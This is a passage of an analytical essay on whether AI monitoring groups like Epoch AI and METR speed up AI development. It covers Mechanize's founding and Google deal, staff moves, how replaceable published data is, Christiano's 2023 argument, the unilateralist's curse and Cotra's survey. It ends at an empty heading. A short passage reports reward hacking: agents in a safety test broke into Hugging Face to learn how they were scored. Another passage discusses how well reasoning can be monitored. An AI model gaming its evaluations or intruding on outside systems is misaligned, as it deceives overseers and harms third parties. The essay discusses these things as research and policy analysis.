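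The first backers included Nat Friedman, Stripe's chief executive Patrick Collison and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In April 2026 Mechanize raised another $9.1 million. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* gives the valuation as $500 million including the new money, so investors in that round got less than 2% of the company. Mechanize says in a job advertisement, *Senior Software Engineer*, that it sells to the leading AI labs.

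In May 2026 Mechanize also published GBA Eval, a benchmark that gives a coding agent 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance handheld console from scratch. According to ifeng's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), Mechanize argued that existing public tests sometimes overstate and sometimes understate how well models can program. Epoch might have given the same reason for a new benchmark.

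That August, Business Insider reported that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 employees and license its technology, which Mechanize could still sell to others. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported that the deal was complete by September. Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August, and more than ten engineers had reportedly followed him. Most of the recruits were working on mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and final tuning. Mechanize continued under a new chief executive, Guive Assadi. The final price is unclear, but $1.5 billion would be about 31 times what Epoch's largest donor has granted it since 2022.

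When Mechanize launched, one forum commenter wondered why anyone was worried, since start-ups with wild ambitions appear all the time and usually fail. Google's interest makes that reply less convincing. But the price reflects only what the team was worth to Google, which had fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI in coding. If the recruits only help Google catch up, the best available models may not improve any sooner. The leaders' advantage would still shrink, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead can itself make the leader take fewer precautions.

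### The founders' case for automation

Barnett and colleagues put total wages at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. They call the potential market "absurdly large", though competition would pass much of the saving on to customers. They expect full automation to bring explosive growth, much higher living standards, and goods and services nobody can yet imagine.

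People who live on their wages might not share in this. Besiroglu told TechCrunch that wages could rise, because people would be more valuable in jobs that AI can't do, and that even if wages fell, people also have income from rents, dividends and government welfare. But full automation, the company's stated goal, would leave no jobs that AI can't do. People would then depend on those other sources of income, and many own little property. One critic argued on a forum that owners of land and capital now trade with workers, instead of simply taking what workers have, partly because they need the workers' labor, a reason that full automation would remove.

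The founders also think the usual arguments about AI risk are weak. Erdil told Patel that companies can train an AI to have the preferences they want, whereas with human workers they can only choose whom to hire. Another forum commenter replied that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both new at the time, had already made it less plausible that aligning AI would be easy.

Before the launch, one of the founders had said that AGI was probably 30 to 40 years away. Someone who believes this has less reason to fear that a small speed-up will catch the world unprepared, and more reason to think that delay harms people alive now. The forecast looks much harder to defend after the progress of 2026.

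In a later essay, *The future of AI is already written*, the founders argued that full automation will come whatever anyone decides. They pointed out that inventors often make the same discovery independently and that isolated societies have developed similar technologies. They concluded that if one company refuses to automate work, another will do it instead.

Even if Mechanize's founders are right that automation is inevitable, its date may not be fixed. Their aim of automating work as soon as possible makes sense only if somebody can change the date, and critics of acceleration care about the date. The founders can consistently believe that full automation is certain and that they are bringing it forward, but then they have to answer these critics by arguing that sooner is better, because inevitability does not justify speeding it up.

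They also bet that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary jobs rather than from "geniuses in a data center", a phrase associated with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. One of Mechanize's investors found this reassuring, and wrote that he was far more concerned about the geniuses than about economically useful AI. But the distinction was always weak, because Mechanize sells software engineering training tasks to frontier labs, and a model that is better at software engineering is also more useful for AI research, so a lab can use it for either purpose.

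### What carried over from forecasting

A researcher who leaves a monitoring organization could take knowledge of what AI still lacks, skill in testing it, a reputation and contacts. The evidence is strongest for the testing skill, because benchmarks and training environments both need realistic tasks and reliable graders. GBA Eval resembles MirrorCode, the program-writing benchmark that Epoch built with METR.

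Much of this skill is ordinary, though. Mechanize advertises for engineers with five years' experience and knowledge of Python, and doesn't require a background in AI. Labs can also buy from competitors. *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune's $43M Series A* (Lazarus, 2026) describes one, Deeptune, that raised almost five times as much as Mechanize did in its 2026 round to build "training gyms" for AI agents. The founders' years at Epoch may have helped them most in deciding which tasks to build and recognizing misleading scores. Besiroglu would have learned something about this from FrontierMath.

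There is much less evidence that they used private knowledge. At the launch, Barnett and colleagues complained that models were unreliable, handled long contexts and images badly, and couldn't carry out long plans. Anyone who had worked with AI agents in early 2025 could have written that list. One critic quoted by Dyos thought the launch nearly confirmed that Epoch's research fed directly into frontier AI development, and others assumed that Mechanize would reuse Epoch's evaluations. None of them pointed to a confidential finding or test that Mechanize had used. Epoch publishes most of its research, so a competitor could have read it without hiring its staff.

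Reputation carried over from Epoch to Mechanize. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* still described the chief executive as notable for co-founding Epoch. A lab choosing between suppliers can't easily tell how good a grader is until it has trained a model with it, so it has reason to value a founder whose tests people already trust.

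Mechanize may also have benefited from contacts made through Epoch. Friedman had paid for the FrontierMath pilot before he invested in Mechanize, and several labs that buy training environments were already Epoch's partners. But Friedman backs many AI companies and might have invested in this one anyway. Nobody has described Epoch leading to a sale for Mechanize, or to an introduction like the one Yudkowsky made between DeepMind's Hassabis and Thiel.

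### The dispute over hiring

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Chris Leong, an AI safety organizer, agreed that forecasting organizations need people with different views to counter bias. But he thought this works only if those who worry less about AI don't use what they learn there to profit from speeding it up. Otherwise, he argued, people will stop talking freely to forecasters, and funders who want to reduce AI risk will have less reason to pay for the work, however good it is.

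Leong thought everyone should listen to the best forecasters, whatever their values and even if they disagreed with him. Whether a donor should help train them is a separate question, because the donor is paying for the skills they gain as well as their forecasts.

An Epoch employee replied that this attitude would lead to an intellectual bubble. The employee wrote that people will use what they learn for the purposes they think best, and that forecasts made only by its own advocates would serve the AI safety community badly.

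Hiring mostly people who worry about AI could distort an organization's forecasts even if every forecaster were honest. Suppose an organization can choose from ten equally skilled people. Six are worried about AI and on average expect AGI in 2030, while four are unworried and on average expect it in 2040. The average for all ten is 2034. If the organization hires only the worried six, its forecast moves four years earlier, though nobody has changed their mind. Hiring this way might have improved forecasts by luck in the past two years, because most people underestimated AI, but an organization can't know in advance which way its forecasters will be wrong.

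Leong suggested that an organization could instead welcome any belief about timelines or risk but expect certain conduct, much as doctors and lawyers accept limits on how they use what clients tell them. He admitted the comparison was imperfect. A doctor keeps particular facts secret, whereas a forecaster mostly takes away general skills, which nobody can leave behind. Another commenter objected that a norm strong enough to stop staff from founding a start-up would also put off nonconformists, so the organization would still select for belief. Contracts that restrict later jobs have much the same problem.

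A general rule against using knowledge in ways a former employer dislikes would also condemn people Leong's side admires. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI over safety and then used his experience to forecast how a lab like it might lose control of AI. When a commenter raised the case of former OpenAI employees, Leong answered that the misuse in Mechanize's case was recklessly accelerating AI. His complaint depends on the view that acceleration is harmful, which the founders reject. They may have been wrong about AI without betraying anyone, unless they had promised donors or colleagues something else, and nobody produced evidence of such a promise.

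Some critics wanted Epoch to be more careful about its projects than about its staff. One thought it should have avoided work such as evaluating how well AI uses a computer, and shouldn't have given Besiroglu the authority to steer it toward such work. But Besiroglu had been associate director since Epoch announced itself, so others never had the chance to decide against promoting him. Avoiding certain projects would also have done little about the general skill Mechanize's founders took with them.

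### Epoch AI's response

Epoch shared the announcement on X and wished the founders well, which some critics took as an endorsement. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in the forum discussion that he had helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and that he had become more skeptical of the risks as he learned more. He added that these were his own views, not Epoch's, and that he tried to make Epoch's work useful to people who disagreed with him. *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* both relied heavily on that work, although he shared neither outlook.

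Sevilla had also written on X that on balance he supported faster AI development, so that people could benefit earlier. Whether explosive growth came in 10 years or 20, he wrote, might matter a great deal for some of his older relatives. He said he would refuse to wait 100 years to cut the risk of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then, but would seriously consider it if the wait made the risk 100 times smaller. He didn't think anyone faced such a choice. Someone who gives future generations the same weight as living people would probably accept the 100-year wait to cut the risk to 1%, so more data about AI progress might not settle Sevilla's disagreement with his critics.

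He said he had turned down chances to join major labs because he thought his work at Epoch did more good. His answers made his position clear, but donors still had a reason to complain. Epoch had raised money and recruited on the same forum, where many readers cared about AI safety. In early 2023 it had sought enough funding to last until September 2025, so it could still have been spending money from donors who thought its leaders were more worried than they now were. One commenter asked whether an organization in that position should offer to return unspent money. Others answered that the donors had paid for data and forecasts and had received them.

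### Where other researchers went

Monitors don't publish figures on what their former employees do. A rough substitute is to follow one early group, the six authors of the 2022 study *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, most of whom helped to build Epoch:

| Researcher | Later work |
|---|---|
| Jaime Sevilla, Anson Ho and Pablo Villalobos | Research at Epoch |
| Lennart Heim | AI policy research, including at the think tank RAND |
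| Marius Hobbhahn | Founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Founded Mechanize, then joined Google DeepMind |

One of the six, Besiroglu, moved into AI development. With so few people, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from less than 1% to 64%. The observed rate is also biased upward, since the group is discussed here partly because he is in it. Adding Barnett and Erdil wouldn't give two more independent cases, because all three left to start the same company.

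Researchers from other monitors have made different kinds of moves. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team became METR, and in 2024 he joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. Kokotajlo and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, both worked at OpenAI first, so people also leave labs for monitors. At least one METR researcher turned down an offer from Anthropic. Such refusals are rarely reported, so departures seem more typical than they are.

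What these people would have done otherwise also matters. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, about 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022, though industry includes far more than frontier labs, and forecasters aren't typical AI graduates. Still, if many forecasters would have gone to AI companies anyway, a monitor may keep more people out of AI development than it sends in. Besiroglu and Barnett had both worked at Metaculus before Epoch, and Besiroglu had also been a research scientist at MIT, according to Welcome to the Jungle's *Software Engineer, Mechanize*. Besiroglu could probably have found a job at a lab years earlier.

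Past moves may not predict future ones well, because labs now pay much more for people who can write and grade hard tasks. A monitoring organization that relies on donations can't match those offers. Its employees who worry about AI may turn them down, as the METR researcher did, but those who think faster AI is good have little reason to refuse.

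## Whether the same information would have appeared anyway

A monitor's data, like its staff, can be replaceable. But investors and legislators have different other sources for the same information, so replaceability may reduce a publication's harm much more than its benefit, or the other way round.

### Calculating the difference a publication makes

Suppose that a piece of information has an effect of size v each month on some group of readers. Others would have supplied a share s of it anyway, and the rest would have stayed missing for T months. The publication's counterfactual effect, or the difference between the world with it and the world without it, is

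v × (1 − s) × T.

Suppose a dataset on data-center construction stays useful for three years, and each month investors' reaction to it does 3 units of harm while legislators' reaction does 1 unit of good. If the data would not otherwise have appeared in that time, publishing it causes 108 units of harm and 36 units of good. But if a commercial analyst would have sold investors the same data after six months, and legislators would have waited two years for it, publishing causes only 3 × 6 = 18 units of harm and 1 × 24 = 24 units of good, so it does slightly more good than harm.

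This answer is sensitive to the assumptions. If legislators could already have got half of what they needed from their own staff, the benefit falls to 12 and publishing is a mistake again. The assumption of a steady monthly effect also fits investors, who trade all the time, better than it fits a legislature that votes on AI once in several years. Early publication can inform a vote in month 12, but the substitute would have arrived in time for a vote in month 30 anyway.

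### The substitutes for each product

Investors have a good alternative to Epoch AI's data on computing power. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI infrastructure research firm, sells a dataset of more than 6,000 data centers with forecasts to 2032. According to SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, the dataset splits OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity between training models and running them, building by building. Epoch's free tracker had only 86 sites in September 2026 (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). Many of the 6,000 presumably contain few AI chips, so the difference in coverage is smaller than it looks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that by December 3 the tracker covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. It also estimates that the tracker's figure for the power capacity of a site's computing equipment is within a factor of 1.4 of the true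 value 80% of the time.

SemiAnalysis sells the dataset only to institutions, which have to ask for the price. SemiAnalysis says in a job advertisement that its clients include government agencies, hedge funds and cloud companies, so a well-funded ministry can buy the same data as investors. Most journalists and members of parliament can't buy it, and subscribers to commercial data usually can't republish it.

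Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a first version covering 13 large American sites and about 15% of global AI computing. Epoch then received $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker. Another nonprofit with that much money could probably have built a free replacement within a year or two.

The best-known academic source of data on the models themselves, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), takes its figures on notable models and their training compute from Epoch's database. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models or of the data they trained them on, so the labs' own publications don't replace that database. Some of Epoch's work also has little commercial value. For example, Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the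 start of 2030. A regulator needs such counts to choose a threshold, but an investor has little reason to pay for them.

Cost estimates are easier to replace. SemiAnalysis sells estimates of what it costs to rent a server, train a model or generate a million tokens. Banks such as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley forecast AI spending for their clients, and the press reports some of their figures. The public has fewer detailed estimates, and Epoch's joint report with the AI Index on the cost of AI development helps fill that gap. Publicly traded companies must also publish audited accounts, but these rarely include the cost of a single training run.

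Labs would lose little if one monitor's hard benchmark didn't exist. They write their own tests and buy others from companies like Mechanize, and nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety keep producing public ones. Labs and investors also create some of the demand. Epoch AI lists a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024 and a $200,000 donation from Leopold Aschenbrenner for another pilot in January 2025. If Epoch had declined, either could have approached someone else. Outsiders would lose more, because a lab that runs its own tests can withhold bad results.

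Readers who want to know which model is best can easily replace the Epoch Capabilities Index with Artificial Analysis' index or the Chatbot Arena rankings. Epoch's index is harder to replace for measuring whether progress has sped up, because the answer depends on how an index spaces its scores. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where modeling assumptions determine the size of each step. Arena-style ratings instead estimate a model's chance of beating another model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 was above the earlier trend, but another index might not show this. Anyone can copy Epoch's method, as Anthropic did, but only because Epoch developed and published it.

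A timeline forecast is easy to replace, because forecasts come from Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the heads of the labs and, increasingly, AI systems. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, whereas anyone can now put a question to an AI forecaster. A careful argument about what would change the timeline is harder to replace. AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, and they are weaker at conditional questions, such as how much a treaty would delay powerful AI. In a test about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Legislators need good answers to conditional questions because they have to choose between policies.

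Assessments made inside labs have no close substitute. Outsiders can test a model after its release, but METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that a model can cause harm during training or internal use, when the public may not know it exists. Labs sometimes publish internal data, as OpenAI did with its pretraining loss, but they choose what to share.

Such an assessment requires access that only the lab can grant. The 2024 post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* found that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in early 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. In 2026 Anthropic could have invited another evaluator, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, so METR is probably easier to replace as an evaluator than its report was as a source of information.

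Nobody has measured how long each product would have been missing. The substitutes suggest these rough guesses:

| Product | Delay for labs and large investors | Delay for legislators and the public |
|---|---|---|
| Compute databases | Under six months | One to two years |
| Cost estimates | Weeks | Under a year |
| Hard benchmarks | Under six months | Up to a year |
| Capability indices | A few months | A few months |
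| Timeline forecasts | Weeks | A few months |
| Assessments inside labs | A year or more | A year or more |

If these guesses are about right, the argument that the same information would have appeared anyway helps the case for publishing compute data the most. It does little to settle whether METR should have published its assessment of Anthropic, because neither rival labs nor legislators had another source for that information.

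### What insiders already know

People who favor publication often argue that labs already know how fast they are progressing, so public data mostly informs everyone else. In an extreme example, secrecy around the atomic bomb project kept information from American legislators more effectively than from the rival Soviet Union. The US government hid the project from nearly all of Congress, and in 1943 the War Department persuaded Senator Harry Truman to stop looking into its spending. Meanwhile, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was passing bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

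Labs don't know everything about their own models, though. *Declare and Justify* (2024) notes that developers can't tell what a system will be able to do until they test it, and sometimes not even then. Labs also learn from monitors' methods. In a survey published by Epoch AI (2026), Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said the company used the method behind the capabilities index to understand its internal models, which supported many kinds of decisions. He added that it was trying to extend the method to forecast dangerous capabilities, so what a lab learns this way may also help safety. Google DeepMind had paid for the research and could presumably have done it alone.

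Smaller developers have fewer resources and learn more from free data. They can find out what computing costs, how much of it their competitors have and which scores they need to match. There are many such developers. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, of which the three most productive organizations (OpenAI, Google and Alibaba) released 42. Public data probably does more to help the others catch up than to advance the best systems, but in some theoretical models of AI races, a smaller gap is itself dangerous.

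Investors are the main difficulty for the argument because they are outsiders too, and Epoch named them among the intended readers of its data-center tracker. The largest investors can pay for alternatives. Sequoia's public-equities arm, for example, commissioned research from Epoch in 2025 on how reinforcement learning scales, and could have bought something similar from a consulting firm. Small investors can't afford this, but a few well-informed funds can move a share price by trading on what they know.

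Legislators can't use private knowledge in the same way. A member who has read a confidential report still has to persuade colleagues, which is easier with a figure that everyone can check. A paid dataset can therefore largely replace a public one in financial markets without replacing it in politics. This difference is better support for the asymmetry argument than the claim that labs already know everything.

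There is some evidence that governments learn from public data. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* says the US Congressional Budget Office discussed Epoch's study of whether training compute could keep growing until 2030. In Epoch's survey, Philip Fox of the KIRA Center said a report on Germany's computing strategy had relied heavily on Epoch's data and informed conversations with senior policymakers. Epoch chose these examples itself, and neither shows that a government changed a decision.

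Governments could easily afford a replacement, since $2.74 million is a trivial sum for them, but gaining the same trust would be harder. Abigail Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch that people in Washington who distrust much of the debate about AI don't suspect Epoch of motivated reasoning. A new government office or a lab's research department might need years to earn that reputation.

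### When "someone else would do it" fails

Counting a monitor's current alternatives can make it look more replaceable than it is, because some of them reuse its data. The AI Index would lose much of its data on models if Epoch stopped collecting it, and the data service GDELT Cloud distributes Epoch's datasets to subscribers. Epoch also relies on other sources. It finds some data centers in commercial databases, and its chip-sales figures use financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

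The count can also be too low, because a university or government agency might have built its own database if Epoch hadn't offered one for free. Estimating replaceability well requires knowing both who collects their own raw data and who would have started to without Epoch, and the second group can't be observed.

The calculation also goes wrong when several organizations each use it to excuse themselves. Suppose two monitors publish the same trend in the same week, and either publication alone would have done 10 units of harm. Each can truthfully say it made no difference, yet together they did 10 units of harm. The calculation can also overstate the total. If the 10 units of harm required both a dataset from one monitor and a forecast from the other, each made a difference of 10, and adding these up gives 20.

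The Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide such effects, averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could have joined. In the first case, whoever comes first adds 10 and the other adds nothing. In the second, whoever comes last adds 10. Each monitor's share is therefore 5 in both cases. This is a fairer way to assign blame, but a monitor can't use it alone to decide whether to publish. In the first case, if the other monitor is certain to publish, holding back alone achieves nothing, and the two would have to agree to hold back together.

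People also take replaceability into account in ordinary moral judgments. *If not me, then who?*, by Wu and Gerstenberg, models how responsible people hold someone for an outcome by simulating what would have happened with another person in their place. But being replaceable is a weaker defense when the replacement would have acted later. Mechanize's founders made a similar argument about automation but left open whether they were making it happen sooner.

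A replacement may also have worse motives. LongPort's *Both Analyst and Investor* reports that SemiAnalysis expects more than $100 million in revenue in 2026, up from $20 million the year before. Most of it comes from research and data for businesses and investors. Epoch spent $5 million in 2025. Brown's *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley* describes SemiAnalysis's founder as a hybrid of media, technology and investing. This doesn't make the firm's data less accurate, because clients who lose money on bad data will stop paying for it, but it does give the firm a strong incentive to serve investors and builders before the public.

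If Epoch closed its data-center tracker to avoid helping investors, the largest investors would still have SemiAnalysis, but legislators would lose their free source. Epoch could reduce the backfire risk more by moving money from work that commercial analysts already do, such as cost estimates, to work they have little reason to do, such as counting the models a proposed law would cover.

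## How people have weighed the benefits against the acceleration

Even when nobody else would have published the same information, publishing it may do more good than harm, depending on whether an informed public is worth more than a few days or weeks of delay. Paul Christiano made the most detailed public attempt at this comparison in an essay from the summer of 2023. He wrote it at the request of the team that later became METR, but spoke only for himself.

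### Christiano's argument

Christiano argued that sharing information about what AI models can and can't do significantly reduces the risk from powerful AI, even if it also attracts investment. He meant test tasks, scores and frank descriptions of agents' strengths and weaknesses, as well as details of an agent's design that evaluators can't easily leave out, even if those details slightly improve on the best existing agents.

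In 2023, AI agents were mostly language models inside hand-written programs called scaffolds. A scaffold such as AutoGPT had the model split a goal into small steps and work through them in English. Christiano thought this was an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, because people could read each step and a good scaffold could reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. He therefore guessed that better agents were good for safety on balance, though he would have hesitated to speed them up on purpose.

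Christiano then considered the benefits of understanding AI's abilities. A lab that underestimates its model may protect it poorly against theft, or wrongly assume that it can't tell a test from real use. Governments are more likely to act if they can see that a model is dangerous. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the costs of acceleration. If better understanding cut the risk by 30%, for example, the acceleration would add back only 3 to 6 percentage points of that. He had several reasons for thinking the cost was low:

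- People outside AI learn the most from published results, since those who work with the models already have a feel for them.
- Enthusiasts were already scaling up AI so fast that recruiting more of them would add less and less.
- The speed of progress depends on chips, money, talent, customers and ideas, so better information can explain only a little of it.
- Recent progress had come mainly from scale, which doesn't require a detailed picture of models' weaknesses.
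- Researchers often have the same idea independently. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had found that it could write out its reasoning.
- Early investment uses up easy improvements and so slows progress later.

The point about scale has weakened the most since 2023, because labs now buy training environments aimed at particular weaknesses, which makes a good description of what models do badly more useful to them. The point about outsiders is also incomplete, because investors are outsiders too. But Christiano's estimate that the benefits are 5 to 10 times the harm leaves room for error. Even at the low end, sharing would still be worthwhile if the harm were four times what he thought.

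### One day now for half a day later

Christiano put numbers on his claim that early investment slows later progress. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would delay later progress by about half a day, so powerful AI would arrive only half a day sooner overall. He also guessed that an extra day would be about twice as useful once AI was very powerful, because researchers could study dangerous behavior in the systems that mattered. If both guesses are right, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost earlier.

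More generally, let r be the part of a day returned later, and v the value of a later day relative to a day now. The net gain from one day of acceleration, measured in present days, is

rv − 1,

so acceleration does no harm if r is at least 1/v. Christiano was sympathetic to values of r from 0 to 0.9, and thought v might often be much higher than 2.

| Part of a day returned (r) | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 4 |
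|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

With values he considered reasonable, a day of acceleration can therefore mean losing a full day or gaining more than two. The break-even result depends entirely on picking the middle of the range.

The value of r also cannot be high for every kind of progress. Speeding up everything by a day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer, with no slowdown later, so r has to average zero. Christiano expected r to be positive in neglected areas and well below zero for computing hardware, where a day gained now would lead to more acceleration later. He expected r to be high for agents because companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models and comparatively little on agents. Labs now invest heavily in training agents, so r for agents has probably fallen.

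The value of v may also have fallen. In 2023, the period when time would be most valuable was still ahead. By late 2026, METR had found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the labs' leaders were discussing limits on their own models. If a day now is worth as much as a day next year, v is 1, and acceleration does harm unless all the lost time is regained later, and time regained after people have lost control of AI is worth nothing.

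One could argue that v is still high because safety researchers will get much more done per day once AI does most of their work. Christiano thought this made no difference overall, because by then it would also be harder to gain a day from having used up some easy improvements earlier.

Even in 2023, he expected further acceleration of AI as a whole to do more harm than good. He thought the world would have been safer if someone had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, on worse computers, because the next steps would then have been slow and prohibitively expensive. But he didn't think going faster in 2023 would make the world safer.

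The argument about returned time therefore gives little support to publishing today. The information may still be worth the cost. If a publication speeds AI up by d days, and its information is as valuable as B extra days of preparation, publishing helps when

B > d(1 − rv).

In the earlier example, investing $10 billion six months early brought powerful AI about 17 hours sooner. Even if none of that time is recovered later, a report that caused this would make up for it by helping people prepare as much as 17 extra hours would. Losing a day does more harm now, when people are ready to use it, but good information also helps them more.

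### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that sharing information about capabilities was probably good overall, but he rejected Christiano's hopes for agents. He knew of almost no task where splitting the work into readable steps beat a well-written prompt, and said that AutoGPT didn't really work. When someone mentioned Voyager, an agent that used a scaffold to play Minecraft, he agreed it was a good example. He expected labs to train agents end to end, by letting a model attempt long tasks in complicated environments and rewarding it for the result. He considered this one of the worst ways to build agents, because they would be hard to check or align.

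Christiano replied that end-to-end training would probably make only a marginal difference. He offered to bet that models would gain more and more from writing out their reasoning and using tools, and he expected them to keep working in steps that people could at least superficially follow.

Habryka was right about the training. *AutoScaffold* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards a standard approach for reasoning and agent tasks. *T1* (2026) describes an agent that was trained purely on the outcomes of its actions and can take more than 300 turns using tools on a single task. *Endless Terminals* (2026) uses a program to generate practice tasks, so people don't have to write each one. Scaffolds still matter, but people no longer have to design them. In *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026), an optimizer improves the code around a fixed model, starting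 from a scaffold that contains no complete strategy.

Christiano was right that models would keep reasoning in words. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said in the podcast interview *The most important graph in AI right now* that models were still not very good at reasoning except "out loud in English", which people can monitor, though she thought this might be about to change. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reasoning models learn to write out their thoughts, but that with longer training, people's ability to monitor them often stops improving or gets worse. Monitoring also works less well on harder tasks. People can still read much of what agents are thinking, but this is a less dependable safeguard than the hand-designed steps Christiano had in mind.

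He was too hopeful about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. In 2023 he thought agents might become as useful as people before reward hacking was a serious problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. METR found that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

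None of this refutes Christiano's overall conclusion, because he thought a better understanding of AI was enough to justify sharing even if better agents weren't safer. Habryka mostly agreed with him about that. But if better agents aren't safer, any design details that a report gives away are only a downside.

### The unilateralist's curse

Christiano also wrote that small groups shouldn't act alone against the consensus about a risk. He believed most AI safety researchers favored sharing this kind of information, and said he would be more doubtful if a majority of some relevant community turned out to oppose it.

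Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why acting alone is risky even for people with good motives. Suppose several people want what is best for everyone, and any of them can take a certain step. Each estimates its value with some random error. If one person's estimate is positive, that person goes ahead, so the most optimistic one decides for all. If each has a chance p of wrongly approving a harmful step, the chance that at least one of N people does so is

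1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the step's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance (p) of taking the harmful step. The chance that at least one person takes it is 58% with five people and 82% with ten.

Publication fits this model well, because one organization can release what all the others have kept private. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy was fueling the Cold War.

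People in this position can share their evidence and reasoning with one another. They can also require a higher estimate of a step's value before they take it. If the true values of possible steps are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is an estimated value of 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who defied the majority have often done great good, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of nuclear attack to be false. Fear of losing money or reputation already discourages people from acting alone, and a rule against it could discourage them too much. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle throughout history might not have been beneficial. The objection is less convincing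 for irreversible steps, such as a monitor releasing a benchmark that labs then copy, than for a medical theory that doctors can drop if it turns out to be bad.

### Cotra's survey

A few weeks after Christiano's essay, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy checked whether she would fall victim to the curse by inviting proposals for measuring the abilities and real-world effects of language models, including the benchmarks that eventually received $25 million. She told the people she consulted that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer. She thought the benefits were greater, because the results could convince people that such AI was coming soon, if that was true, and let them base precautions on measured abilities.

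Cotra wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for years on reducing existential risk from AI, and 30 replied. She asked whether the program would be positive or negative, leaving aside what else she could do with her time:

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first instincts were more mixed, with 16 liking the idea and 11 feeling torn. Those who let Cotra name them included Christiano, Daniel Kokotajlo, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan and Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the paper on the curse. Habryka leaned positive, as long as the money didn't pay for something like a $5 million run training leading models on many game environments.

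A commenter argued that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, picked the respondents herself, and began her request by saying what she wanted to launch. She could also see who gave each answer. Some respondents may have hoped for money from the program they were judging. Cotra did rule out grants to Christiano's evaluations team because she was married to him.

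Pressure to please a funder probably made the support look stronger than it was, but it is unlikely to have hidden a majority against the program, because at least 15 of the 30 would have had to conceal their opposition. The people who didn't reply couldn't have reversed the result either, since 25 is more than half of 47.

The choice of respondents is a more serious problem. Cotra tried to include academics, lab employees, policy researchers and people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and 25 of the 30 rated their views as largely independent. But they all worked on the same problem and had read many of the same arguments. If the correlation between any two people's errors was 0.3, the average of 30 opinions would be only about as accurate as the average of three independent ones. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety* made a similar complaint about a later poll of the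 field's leaders, whose organizers had invited people partly for their views and given them memos to read before polling them.

The answers also don't measure how good or bad people expected the program to be. If 25 people each expect a gain of 1 and one person expects a loss of 30, 25 of the 26 answers are positive but the average expected effect is negative. Cotra also told respondents to judge their confidence by their own usual standards, so someone who is never more than 55% sure about AI strategy could answer "positive" at 55%. The survey is good evidence that Cotra wasn't going against her colleagues' views, but much weaker evidence that those views were right.

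### Soares's doubt

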